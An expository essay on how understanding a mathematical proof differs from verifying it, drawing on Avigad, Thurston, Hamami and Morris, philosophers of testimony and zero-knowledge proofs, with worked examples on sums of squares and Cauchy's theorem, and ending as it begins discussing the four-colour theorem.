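# Passing mathematical understanding between people and machines

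## How does understanding a theorem differ from knowing that it is true?

People understand a piece of mathematics when they can do more than say that it is true, such as explain why it holds, rebuild its proof or use its ideas on another problem. Mathematicians pass this understanding to one another by teaching, talking and writing, with uneven success. AI systems now prove theorems too, including some that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This raises the questions of whether people can pass their understanding to machines and whether machines can teach people what they have found. Both answers depend on what understanding is and how it differs from knowing that a theorem is true.

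A proof is an argument that leads from accepted starting points (axioms, definitions, earlier theorems) to a new statement, by steps that each follow from what came before. In journals and textbooks, mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols and leave out whatever they expect a trained reader to fill in. A formal proof includes every step and uses a fixed logical language with a fixed set of permitted steps, so a program can check each step by its form alone, whatever the symbols mean. A mathematician's essay in Boston Review illustrates this with a syllogism about AI, the game of Go and mathematics. The result of the check would be the same if the letter that stands for mathematics stood for a monkey or for Manitoba.

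A proof assistant is a language for formal proofs together with the software that checks them. Most recent formal proofs are in an assistant called Lean. The assistant's kernel, a small core program, accepts or rejects each formal proof. Because the kernel is small, people can inspect it closely, and then they need not trust whoever wrote the proof. They do still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant. Not having to trust the writer matters more now that the writer is often a language model, an AI system that has learned from a large body of text to predict and produce text. A language model can make mistakes in a proof whether it writes in English or in Lean, but in Lean the kernel will reject the faulty step. Verification means establishing that a proof is correct, with a proof assistant or by any other method, whether or not anyone understands it.

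### Two proofs of one theorem

Mathematicians often prove the same theorem more than once, which they would have little reason to do if they wanted only verification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* lists why they do this among the questions that an older philosophy of mathematics neglected. In *Mathematical Understanding*, the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) discusses the question using an example from number theory.

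Diophantus, writing in Greek in antiquity, noted that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is a sum of two squares in two ways, 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². In general, if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product.

The first proof needs only school algebra. Call the two numbers a² + b² and c² + d², multiply out the brackets, then subtract 2abcd in one place and add it back in another:

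(a² + b²)(c² + d²)
= a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²
= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)
= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Every line is easy to check, and the last is a sum of two squares. With a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2, it gives 4² + 7². A reader who has checked the lines knows that the theorem is true, but not why anyone would have thought of 2abcd. In Avigad's judgement, this proof "leaves the result mysterious".

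The second proof starts further away, with the Gaussian integers. These are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. Now −1 has two square roots, i and −i, and addition and multiplication do not distinguish between them: replace i by −i all the way through a correct calculation and it stays correct. The conjugate of a Gaussian integer α, written α* here, is what this swap turns it into, so the conjugate of a + bi is a − bi. Since the swap keeps calculations correct, the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates: (αβ)* = α*β*. Next, define the norm of α as α times its conjugate:

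N(α) = αα* = (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² − i²b² = a² + b²

So "sum of two squares" and "norm of a Gaussian integer" are two descriptions of the same numbers. And norms multiply:

N(αβ) = (αβ)(α*β*) = (αα*)(ββ*) = N(α)N(β)

If x and y are sums of two squares, they are the norms of some Gaussian integers α and β. Then xy is the norm of αβ, so it is also a sum of two squares.

The two proofs make the theorem equally certain, but they differ in what a reader can do next. The second, for example, accounts for both of Diophantus's ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. The number 13 is the norm of both 3 + 2i and its conjugate 3 − 2i. Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, so 65 = 4² + 7², and multiplying it by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i, so 65 = 8² + 1².

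Understanding also carries over to other problems. Replacing i with a square root of −2 changes the norm to a² + 2b², so the product of two numbers of that form must also have that form. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4². The same reader can see that extending the argument to sums of three squares would require a way of multiplying triples of whole numbers under which the norms multiply as well. No such multiplication exists, because 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares (5 = 2² + 1² + 0²) but their product, 15, is not.

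Someone who has seen only the first proof could still find all of this. Swapping the plus and minus signs on 2abcd immediately gives 8² + 1². But nothing in the algebra indicates that the swap is worth trying, or which other expressions will behave the same way.

### Checking and understanding

In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked whether understanding a proof consists in checking that each step is correct. He answered that for some people it does, but that most also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another". As long as the order seems arbitrary, they do not think they have understood. The subtraction of 2abcd seems arbitrary in this way until the reader sees what it is for. In *Understanding in mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2024) hold that a reader understands a proof by reconstructing the plan behind it. They cite Poincaré's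 remark alongside a very similar one from 1950 by Bourbaki, the collective pen name of a group of French mathematicians.

A kernel performs only the check that Poincaré thought insufficient. Before kernels existed, that check was hard to separate from understanding in practice. A fully formal version of an ordinary published proof can be enormously long, and a single error invalidates the conclusion, so mathematicians can hardly have been judging proofs by working through such versions in their heads. Avigad's short answer is that they judge proofs by understanding them. William Thurston, drawing on his own experience as a mathematician, had made a similar point in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), writing that mathematical results are reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about ideas, and that people are not very good at checking formal correctness. He thought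 formal proofs were out of reach for the time being. Now that they are feasible, people can be certain that a theorem is true without anyone having understood its proof.

Thurston, who had won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry and topology, wrote of mathematicians, "What we are producing is human understanding." He wanted this view to replace the one in which mathematicians start from definitions and add to a growing stock of theorems. He thought the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem reflected a desire for understanding more than doubt about the result. He also gave the example of a beginner who uses a computer to print the first 10,000 primes and finds that the printout isn't what he wanted.

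Thurston also showed how much a definition can leave out. He listed different ways of thinking about the derivative of a function: the slope of a tangent line, the speed of something moving, the best straight-line approximation near a point, what the graph looks like under an ever stronger microscope, and the condition on small quantities that students learn as the official definition. Each took him time and effort to absorb and reconcile with the others. He warned that the differences between them "start to evaporate" once someone translates them into precise formal language.

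Thurston may not speak for mathematicians in general. His essay was partly a self-defence, since it answered an article in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says this context is often forgotten. Jaffe and Quinn replied, in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, that he was describing what a teacher might wish for students and had avoided the key issues, including the role of proof in the written record. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says*, contrast the essay with the testimony of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital tools and describe a very different practice.

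Some prominent mathematicians share his view today. Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) records a discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 in which Akshay Venkatesh questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics and compared his own work to storytelling. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, agreed, and said that mathematicians have always valued human understanding but have used various proxies for it. The disagreement is over which product matters more, so someone who sides with Jaffe and Quinn can still grant that the two proofs about sums of squares leave a reader in different positions.

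### Understanding as a set of abilities

Agreeing that understanding matters is easier than defining it. The essay in Boston Review says that no two philosophers now working on the question define understanding in the same way, and that whether one thinks an AI system understands mathematics may depend on whose definition one prefers.

Avigad proposes that to understand some mathematics is to have the abilities that allow one to reason with it successfully. He starts from how people explain what they mean when they say that someone understands a piece of mathematics, which is always by describing what that person can do. In a 2008 passage that *The Mark of Understanding* (Delarivière and Van Kerkhove, 2021) quotes at length, he explains what a teacher means by saying that a student understands group theory (the study of symmetry in the abstract). The student can define a group, give examples,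 recognise the group structure of the whole numbers under addition, use the standard theorems, and solve the exercises in an elementary textbook.

Reasoning needs such abilities because at any point in the search for a proof a person could introduce a new object, recall any of a thousand facts or draw any of countless conclusions, and nearly all of these lead nowhere. For Avigad, knowledge is the stock of definitions, theorems and proofs that someone has at a given moment, and understanding is what enables them to use that stock and add to it. The account applies to communities as well as individuals. Number theorists will say that Bernhard Riemann's work on the zeta function, a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, made it possible for others to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. Much of Riemann's contribution was a definition and some of its properties, and the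 advance lay in what these enabled mathematicians to do.

We can describe an ability without saying how it is carried out. For example, recognising that a statement about whole numbers is a special case of a theorem in algebra is the same ability however it is done. Avigad therefore leaves the mechanisms to cognitive science and computer science, and describes students, experts, neural networks and research communities in the same terms. But he wants to do more than list outward behaviour. Large abilities depend on smaller ones, as adding long numbers depends on adding single digits and keeping track of their places, and a good description would break large abilities down far enough to explain the performance.

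For a theorem and its proof, the abilities that matter most come down to four. A person who understands can:

1. Explain what a step is for. The conjugate enters the second proof because it turns a sum of two squares into a product.
2. Reconstruct the proof from its leading idea, with the text closed and without having learned the lines by heart.
3. Adapt it to a related problem, as with a² + 2b².
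4. See where it would fail, that is, which assumption carries which step and what breaks without it, as with three squares.

The second and third of these abilities are close to Avigad's statement that understanding a proof includes being able to discover it and others like it, though he does not present the four as a list. The first and fourth resemble abilities that Delarivière and Van Kerkhove name, such as explaining in different words and answering questions about what would happen if things were different. All four come in degrees, and a student may manage the first but not the third.

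### Rival accounts

One older tradition places the difference in the proof instead of the reader. In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner distinguished proofs that explain their theorems from proofs that merely establish them. For Steiner, an explanatory proof uses a characterising property of something the theorem mentions, and lets the reader see that the result depends on that property. Applying the same idea to a different object should then produce a related theorem. The Gaussian proof does well by this standard, since replacing the square root of −1 with the square root of −2 produces a new theorem.

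Steiner's distinction set off a long debate, and no philosophical account of explanatory proof has won wide acceptance, according to *Functional explanation in mathematics* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2019). The paper explores the reverse approach, defining an explanation as whatever generates understanding in the right circumstances. *Mathematical Explanation and Understanding* (D'Alessandro and Lehet, 2022) criticises the details of this proposal but defends the same general view. If this view is right, defining understanding in terms of explanatory proofs would be circular. The same proof can also enlighten one reader and baffle another. For example, the Gaussian proof explains little to somebody who has never encountered complex numbers.

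The other main rival view starts from the experience of understanding, which often comes with a jolt. Avigad grants that the Gaussian proof gives even experts a warm feeling. Some philosophers describe understanding as "grasping" or "seeing" how things hang together, and Linda Zagzebski makes awareness part of it: nobody can understand something without understanding that they do. As Delarivière and Van Kerkhove point out, hardly anyone now defends the bare feeling as the mark of understanding, because people can have it and be mistaken, or lack it and be perfectly competent. Psychological work on overconfidence and hindsight gives reason to expect that people often have the feeling when they are mistaken. Grasping is harder to dismiss, but its defenders tend to mention abilities when they say what it involves. Stephen Grimm writes of being able to answer questions about what would have happened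 if things had been different, and Alison Hills of having a relationship between two propositions under one's control. Zagzebski's requirement also seems too strong for mathematics, because mathematicians find it notoriously hard to say what they do when they prove a theorem.

An obvious objection to the abilities account is that the same performance can come from understanding, luck, rote memory or blindly following a rule. A student who has memorised the Gaussian proof writes exactly the same thing as a student who understands it. On this view, the difference must therefore lie in the student's mind rather than in the performance.

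Delarivière and Van Kerkhove reply that the difference lies in what else a person can do. Someone with an ability would succeed across a range of circumstances, including many that never arise, whereas a lucky guess fails as soon as the circumstances change. Understanding also takes a whole set of abilities. The memoriser can recite the proof correctly but cannot repair a version with a mistake in it, put it in other words or say what happens to it for three squares.

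The reply seems sound, but it makes every attribution of understanding an estimate that a new failure can overturn. The definition requires "sufficient" abilities for the context, and there is no general rule for how many are sufficient. Whether a test is fair also depends on what the person has already seen. The case of a² + 2b² is a fair test for a reader who has never seen it worked out, so anyone who has followed the argument this far needs a different one, such as a² + 3b².

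## Can understanding be passed on by telling?

People learn most of what they know from others. If a reliable mathematician tells someone that a theorem is true, that person then knows that it is true and can use it in further work without seeing a proof. Whether telling can also pass on understanding depends on what the speaker would have to convey.

Hamami and Morris hold that understanding a proof means grasping its plan, which they describe as a tree of goals. The top goal is to prove the theorem. Below it are smaller goals that would together achieve it, and these may split again until every branch ends in a step that a person can carry out directly. They borrow the idea from Michael Bratman's philosophy of action, in which the intention to build a house leads to more specific intentions, such as digging the foundations.

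Hamami and Morris's smallest example is the theorem that n² + 3n is even for every whole number n. The plan is to treat even and odd numbers separately. If n is even, then n = 2k for some whole number k, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 3k). If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1, and n² + 3n = 2(2k² + 5k + 2). Both results are twice a whole number. To understand this proof, a reader has to recover the tree, which means seeing that both calculations come from the single decision to split into cases. Hamami and Morris call this tracking. The reader must also be able to reach that decision by their own reasoning, which Hamami and Morris call rationality. That is easy here because splitting into even and odd is a standard thing to try with a statement about all whole numbers.

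A reader can do this for some branches and not for others, so understanding comes in degrees, and we can say exactly where it is missing. Verification requires neither tracking nor rationality. The checker follows the steps in the order they are written, which is rarely the order in which they were planned. Hamami and Morris give the example of a flight, where choosing a bus to the airport is one of the last decisions a traveller makes, even though taking it is one of the first steps of the trip.

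### A proof with its plan missing

Hamami and Morris apply their account to a proof that James McKay published in 1959, which is easy to check but hard to understand. The proof is about finite groups. A group is a collection of elements with a rule for multiplying them. One element, written 1, leaves every element it multiplies unchanged, and every element has an inverse that multiplies with it to give 1. Moving the brackets in a product doesn't change the result, but changing the order of the elements may. For example, the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle (two rotations, three flips, and leaving it as it is) form a group if "multiply" means doing one after the other.

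The theorem is Cauchy's. If a prime number p divides the number of elements in a group, then the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1 is a multiple of p. Since 1 is always a solution, there must be others. In the triangle group, x² = 1 has four solutions (1 and the flips) and x³ = 1 has three (1 and the rotations).

McKay's proof, slightly reworded, goes like this:

> Let the group have n elements, and let S be the set of all lists (a₁, …, aₚ) of p elements whose product, taken in order, is 1. S has nᵖ⁻¹ members. Two lists are in the same class if rotating one, by moving entries from the back to the front, gives the other. A list whose entries are all equal is alone in its class. Every other class has p members. Let r be the number of solutions of xᵖ = 1, which is also the number of one-member classes, and let s be the number of classes with p members. Then r + sp = nᵖ⁻¹, so p divides r.

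Checking this takes a few minutes. S has nᵖ⁻¹ members because the first p − 1 entries can be anything, and the last must then be the inverse of their product. A list of prime length p with at least two different entries has p different rotations. Since p divides both nᵖ⁻¹ and sp, it also divides their difference, r.

A reader who has checked all this may still wonder why anyone would look at lists with product 1, rotate them, or count them twice. The reader can recover the tree by working back from the last line and seeing that the two counts of S are there to show that p divides r. But the reader could not have decided to count S twice, so on Hamami and Morris's account the rationality part is missing.

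They restore it by starting with the smallest prime. For p = 2 the theorem says that a group with an even number of elements has an even number of solutions of x² = 1. That is a statement about products of two elements, so it makes sense to look at a multiplication table. This is the one for the triangle group, where d and f are the rotations and a, b and c the flips:

| × | 1 | d | f | a | b | c |
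|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | d | f | a | b | c |
| d | d | f | **1** | c | a | b |
| f | f | **1** | d | b | c | a |
| a | a | b | c | **1** | d | f |
| b | b | c | a | f | **1** | d |
| c | c | a | b | d | f | **1** |

1. The solutions of x² = 1 are the elements with a 1 on the diagonal. There are four.
2. Every row contains exactly one 1, because every element has exactly one inverse. So the table has as many 1s as the group has elements, an even number.
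3. Away from the diagonal the 1s come in pairs. If xy = 1, then yx = y(xy)y⁻¹ = 1 as well. In this table the pair is df and fd.
4. Taking pairs away from an even number leaves an even number, so the number of 1s on the diagonal is even.

The 1s in the table marked pairs with product 1, so for p = 3 the natural replacement is the set S of triples with product 1. Swapping the two members of a pair also needs a replacement, a rearrangement of a triple that keeps its product at 1. Exchanging two neighbours can change the product, since abf = 1 in the table but afb = f. Moving the last entry to the front works, by the same calculation as before: if xyz = 1, then zxy = z(xyz)z⁻¹ = 1. This move groups the triples into sets of three, except for those with three equal entries, like (d, d, d), which correspond to the solutions of x³ = 1. In the triangle group, 36 triples have product 1. Three of them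 correspond to solutions, and the other 33 form 11 sets of three. The argument is the same for any larger prime.

McKay printed the p = 2 argument in a few lines just before the proof, and wrote that the proof generalises it. Those lines let a reader see how somebody could have thought of the proof, though they don't make the theorem more certain. Hamami and Morris picked the example themselves and didn't test it on readers, so it illustrates their account more than it confirms it. The account may also be too narrow. When they sort Avigad's list of abilities that go with understanding a proof, they put the ability to suggest generalisations under verification. That seems odd for McKay's proof, whose whole plan is to generalise the p = 2 argument.

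A bare proof lacks what Morris, in *Motivated Proofs* (2019), calls motivation. A proof is motivated if mathematicians can identify the task that each step performs and where each step could reasonably have come from. The proof doesn't have to report how its author found it. In *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (2026), the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers complains that much of the mathematical literature is unmotivated, full of definitions whose use becomes clear only long after they appear. He considers this a problem for people learning to do research and for AI systems that train on the literature.

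### Thurston's two fields

Missing plans may also affect whole fields of research. Thurston describes two that he worked in, with opposite results.

The first was the theory of foliations, which studies ways of dividing a space into layers. Thurston entered it as a graduate student, when it was attracting a lot of attention, and quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another not to go into it because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. He thought the field still had many interesting and approachable questions.

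He blamed two things. First, his papers were in the usual formidable style. They assumed a background that few readers shared and contained cryptic remarks, such as one about the "helical wobble" of a foliation, that most readers could not understand. Second, he had misjudged what other people wanted. He thought they wanted answers, in the form of powerful theorems to apply, but they wanted understanding of their own even more. They also wanted theorems of their own to prove, since mathematicians build careers on the credit for them.

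Later he turned to three-dimensional spaces. Over several years he developed an intuition for them, conjectured that all of them have a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved this for a large class. At first hardly anyone could follow him: "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community." At a workshop in 1980 he found that some parts of the proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, and the reverse was true of others.

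This time he put most of his effort into the concepts. He sent notes on his way of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish proofs of everything he knew how to prove, which left room for others. He wrote that by 1994 quite a number of mathematicians had a working understanding of the subject, and that it was thriving. *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020) describes later proofs of conjectures that he formulated or whose solution depended crucially on his work.

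This is one man's account of his own career, and he changed two things at once. The second field may have grown because he shared his concepts, because he left theorems for others to prove, or both. Jaffe and Quinn saw the same episode as a failure of publication. In a passage that *Mathematical Illustration* quotes, they called it a grand insight with "beautiful but insufficient hints". Thurston's own essay gives them some support, since readers of his notes often told him that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. But those readers were at least working on the material, whereas he got almost no feedback when he published papers with the substantive parts of the proof.

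In his 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis goes further than Thurston and treats theorems mainly as a proxy for concepts. As evidence, he cites one of his own preprints. He knew its main theorem was true and straightforward to prove as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem ought to exist and finding definitions that made it easy to state. He never submitted the preprint to a journal, but its definitions ended up in a 700-page book on the subject, and he used one of them to settle a well-known conjecture. Although that result made his reputation, he describes the David who solved the conjecture as a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions.

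Bessis thinks mathematicians could reward theorems for so long because anyone who proved a hard one had almost certainly found a new idea. AI systems can break that link by producing correct proofs that nobody can interpret. He argues that such proofs don't add to mathematics in a way that others can build on, though he allows that they may have considerable value of another kind. In his view, mathematics changes how people see things, and copying a result can't do that. He admits that this is an opinion and that some mathematicians think the whole point is to solve unsolved problems. Thurston himself remarked that people sometimes want a result only to quote and rely on. Still, if Bessis is right about his definitions, other mathematicians got them from his writing and found them useful, so the text did pass on something of value, even if copying a result may not be enough.

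### Taking someone's word for it

Philosophers call learning from what others say "testimony", and they usually hold that it can pass on knowledge but not understanding. As Federica Malfatti reports, Linda Zagzebski wrote in 2009 that understanding "cannot be given to another person at all". In her view, a good teacher can at most set up circumstances in which understanding tends to arise and hope that the student gets there. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy had a similar worry. *Learning from Theaetetus* (Longworth, 2015) recalls that Hardy compared the mathematician to an observer of a landscape, and saw that the comparison, pushed far enough, would leave mathematicians able to "do nothing but point".

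Alison Hills defends the view for morality, and her argument applies equally well to mathematics. To understand why something is true, she argues, a person needs to be able to do six things, more or less. With the p = 2 argument as the example, they are:

1. Follow someone else's explanation of why the number of solutions is even.
2. Give the explanation in one's own words.
3. Draw the conclusion from the reason: the other 1s pair off, so the number on the diagonal must be even.
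4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, as when triples fall into threes.
5. Supply the reason, given the conclusion.
6. Supply the similar reason, given the similar conclusion.

Hills's list shows how someone can know why a theorem is true without understanding why. Suppose a student trusts a lecturer who says that Cauchy's theorem holds because certain lists fall into sets of p. The student knows the reason as well as the theorem. But if the student cannot say what the lists are or do anything with them, the student lacks items 2 to 6.

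In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa objects to Hills's list. She takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's conception is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much. If understanding is this closely tied to knowledge, it is harder to see why testimony should pass on knowledge but not understanding. John Greco treats this as a problem for any account that makes understanding a kind of knowledge, including his own Aristotelian account.

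In *Testifying Understanding*, Boyd (2015) gives cases in which telling seems to be enough. In one, two people are watching baseball, and only one knows the game well. The pitcher deliberately throws four bad balls, which gives the batter a free trip to first base. The expert explains that this batter is extremely good and the next one relatively poor, so giving him first base is safer than letting him hit. The novice then understands the pitcher's choice. Boyd calls this easy understanding. What is easy depends on the hearer, so an expert can also come to understand a complex matter by being told, if it is simple for them.

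Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, disputes arguments for the usual view that testimony cannot transmit understanding. One is that understanding takes more mental effort than knowledge. Another is that knowledge passes by trust, and a hearer who relies on trust does not look for the reasons that understanding requires. Malfatti favours a more liberal idea of what counts as transmission, but gives no positive argument that understanding can be transmitted.

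McKay's proof shows that much of this disagreement is about words. Suppose one student hears only the theorem, another hears the proof without the introduction, and a third also hears the p = 2 argument, with the advice to do the same for lists of p. The first student knows the theorem and can use it, and the second can also verify it. Only the third is likely to understand the proof, after being told just a few more sentences than the second.

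The effect of those sentences fits Hamami and Morris's two conditions. The structure of the plan consists of facts, such as that the proof counts S twice to show that p divides r, and a student can accept these on someone's word. But Hamami and Morris also require readers to reproduce the reasoning themselves, which nobody can do for them. The advice to generalise can prompt the step from pairs to lists of p, but the student still has to take it. To this extent Zagzebski and Hills are right.

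Boyd can answer that an experienced algebraist takes that step at once, with no more effort than the novice at the baseball game. The pessimist may reply that the algebraist understands because of training, not because of being told. But gaining knowledge from testimony also depends on the hearer. Someone who doesn't know what a group is can learn from a lecturer that a certain sentence is true, but not much more. Telling always relies on the hearer's background, and although understanding requires more background than knowledge does, that looks like a difference of degree.

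If transmission is any process by which one party's understanding leads another to have it too, then telling can transmit understanding, and Zagzebski's good teacher does this. The pessimists are right that the telling alone does not show whether it has worked. Finding out takes a new question, such as what goes wrong in the proof if 4 replaces the prime. A student who understands the proof can find that the list (a, b, a, b) returns to its starting point after two rotations, so the lists no longer fall neatly into groups of four. The same student may notice that a solution of x⁴ = 1 can already satisfy x² = 1. Every symmetry of a non-square rectangle satisfies x² = 1, so a group with four elements need not contain an element whose fourth power is the first to equal 1.

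### When the speaker may not understand

On Zagzebski's view, neither a human teacher nor a machine can hand understanding over, but either might create the conditions for it. A printed page creates those conditions without understanding anything. However, McKay understood what he put on his page, while a language model's explanation of a new proof may have been produced without anyone understanding it.

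Malfatti (2019) argues in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* that a speaker can help hearers understand something the speaker doesn't, provided that the speaker understands the theory or representation through which the hearers come to understand it. She therefore rejects the idea that testimony transmits understanding in the way it is commonly thought to transmit knowledge, with hearers getting only what the speaker already has. If that idea were right, a machine without understanding would have none to pass on. On Malfatti's account, a lecturer might explain the multiplication table well without seeing that it leads to a proof for every prime, and a student could then see it. To do the same, a machine would need at least the lecturer's command of the table.

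Hamami and Morris ask for even less. They discuss a short proof by induction, written by the 2022 language model NaturalProver, that the size of a sum of complex numbers is never more than the sum of their sizes. Presumably no planning went into it. A person can still read it as if it had a plan, but will be constructing that plan rather than recovering it. People have done this with human proofs too. Some of Euler's and Gauss's arguments in number theory make better sense in terms of group theory, which came later, so today's readers can have reasons for the steps that Euler and Gauss could not have had. NaturalProver's proof follows a familiar textbook pattern, but a long machine proof might not follow any plan that a person would find reasonable, and reading it as if it did would then not help much.

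The speaker's reliability also matters less for understanding than for knowledge. A student who takes Cauchy's theorem on trust from an unreliable source does not know it, even though the theorem is true. But a student who works through the table can check every step, whether a person or a machine supplied it. Only students who do this work are protected from an unreliable source. The check also covers only the mathematics, so it can't confirm a machine's claim that this is how it found the proof.

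A speaker's lack of understanding is most likely to show when the hearer asks a question. Thurston observed that one specialist can often explain a new theorem to another in minutes, while a talk on it takes an hour and a paper takes hours or days to read. He put this down to people using gestures, pictures and sounds in conversation, and concentrating on whatever needs the most attention. His 1,200 correspondents had only his notes, and many of them wrote back for more explanation. A speaker who could only repeat the notes would not have helped them. Similarly, a student who asks why p has to be prime needs someone who can come up with (a, b, a, b). On the abilities account, a machine that can reliably answer many such questions it has not met before has a good part of what understanding the proof consists of. A machine that can't may still get a student started, as a printed page can.

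## How can a proof convince completely and teach nothing?

A student who checks McKay's proof without the p = 2 argument has no doubts left about Cauchy's theorem, but may have learned little that helps with the next problem. There are two kinds of more extreme case. In the first, someone keeps a proof secret and still convinces other people that it exists. Cryptographers have an exact theory of such proofs. In the second, the whole proof is public, but readers still can't learn what they wanted to know from it. The best-known example is the proof of the four-colour theorem.

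### Convincing someone by answering questions

In the 1980s computer scientists began to study proofs as conversations between a prover and a verifier, either of which may be a person or a program. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) call an exchange an interactive proof if the prover almost always convinces the verifier when the statement is true, and no prover has more than a tiny chance of doing so when it is false. The prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier has only a reasonable amount but can toss coins in secret.

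One of their examples uses the remainders left after dividing by a number x. With x = 7, the squares of 1 to 6 leave 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, so 1, 2 and 4 count as squares but 3 does not. When x is large and its factors are unknown, nobody knows a fast way to tell which remainders count as squares.

Suppose the prover claims that some number y is not a square. The verifier secretly squares a random number, tosses a coin to decide whether to multiply the square by y, and sends the prover the result. The prover has to say which way the coin fell. If y is not a square, multiplying a square by y never gives a square, so a prover that can recognise squares will always be right. If y is a square, the verifier sends a random square either way, and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

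An honest verifier already knows the answer to each question it asks. A dishonest one could send the number 42 instead and learn whether 42 is a square, which it may have been unable to compute itself. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed a safer version and wrote their definition to cover dishonest verifiers too.

Under that definition, an exchange is a zero-knowledge proof if the verifier could have produced everything it sees without the prover, given only that the statement is true. More exactly, for every strategy the verifier might follow, there must be a program, the simulator, whose output no efficient test can tell apart from the real exchange. The verifier could then extract anything useful from the simulator's output that it could extract from the conversation. It gains nothing substantial "except of course conviction", as Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991) put it in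 *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*.

### Three colours and locked boxes

Goldreich and colleagues' main example is about colouring. Draw a dot in each country of a map and a line between any two countries that share a border. The result is a graph, and the lines are its edges. (Graphs need not come from maps.) The prover claims that three colours are enough to give the two ends of every edge different colours. Showing the colouring would prove this but would also give the colouring away, so the two parties do the following instead:

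1. The prover takes its colouring and swaps the three colours around at random. For example, everything red may become blue, everything blue green, and everything green red.
2. The prover puts each dot's colour in a locked box marked with the dot's number, and hands over all the boxes without the keys.
3. The verifier picks an edge at random.
4. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that edge. If the colours inside are the same, the verifier rejects the claim.

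They repeat this many times, with new boxes and a new random swap each time.

If the graph has no three-colouring, then at least one edge is bad, whatever the prover puts in the boxes. With E edges, the verifier picks a bad one with a chance of at least 1/E, so a cheating prover survives a round with a chance of at most 1 − 1/E. Take a country with a ring of five others around it. Its graph has 10 edges, five from the centre to the ring and five around the ring. The ring alone needs three colours, which leaves none for the centre. A cheating prover can get down to one bad edge but no further, so its chance of surviving 100 rounds is

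(1 − 1/10)¹⁰⁰ = 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027

or about 0.003%. Goldreich and colleagues use E² rounds, which is 100 here, and this keeps the chance below e⁻ᴱ for any graph.

If the prover is honest, the verifier ends up with 100 pairs of different colours. It can't piece them together into a colouring, because red in one round has nothing to do with red in the next.

The simulator shows that the verifier learns nothing from the pairs. To fake a round, the verifier picks an edge, puts two different random colours in the boxes at its ends, fills the other boxes with junk and locks them all. It then chooses which edge to open, by whatever rule it would have used with a real prover. It keeps the round if this is the edge it prepared, and otherwise discards it and tries again. The locked boxes don't reveal which edge it prepared, so this takes about E attempts on average, and the rounds it keeps look exactly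 like real ones.

A recording of the conversation therefore can't be used to convince anyone else, since the verifier could have faked it. The verifier can pass the result on only by asking others to trust it. The verifier itself is convinced only because it chose the edges after the prover had locked the boxes.

### From colourings to theorems

Nobody knows a fast way to find a three-colouring of a large graph, even when one exists. A program can translate a statement into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement has a reasonably short proof that a machine can check quickly. Anyone who has the proof can turn it into the colouring. Roughly, this works because a mechanical check is a long series of tiny steps, and for each step, the program can build a piece of graph that has a three-colouring only if the step is right.

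Blum (1987), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, applied this idea to the whole of mathematics. Given any formal system, any theorem in it and a limit on the length of the proof, a program can translate the question of whether some proof within the limit passes the check into one about a graph. So anyone with a formal proof can convince others that the theorem is true and that they have a proof, while revealing nothing else except the limit. Without a limit, the work of checking could grow without bound, and so could the graph. One of Blum's examples was Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had yet proved. His own protocols split the evidence into two pieces instead of E, so a cheat's chances halve each round, and 15 rounds do about as well as the 100 above.

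Over a computer network, encryption has to replace the boxes. Goldreich and colleagues assume that secure encryption exists, which would follow from the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product seems to be hard. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. Only the secrecy depends on this assumption. Each encrypted colour can be decrypted in only one way, so the prover can't change a colour after learning which edge the verifier picked.

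### A public proof with hundreds of cases

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer, and they kept no part of the proof secret.

The proof starts by supposing that the theorem is false and taking a map with the fewest countries that needs a fifth colour, so any smaller map needs at most four. No country in this map can have only three neighbours. If one did, we could erase it, colour the rest with four colours, and put it back in a colour that its neighbours don't use.

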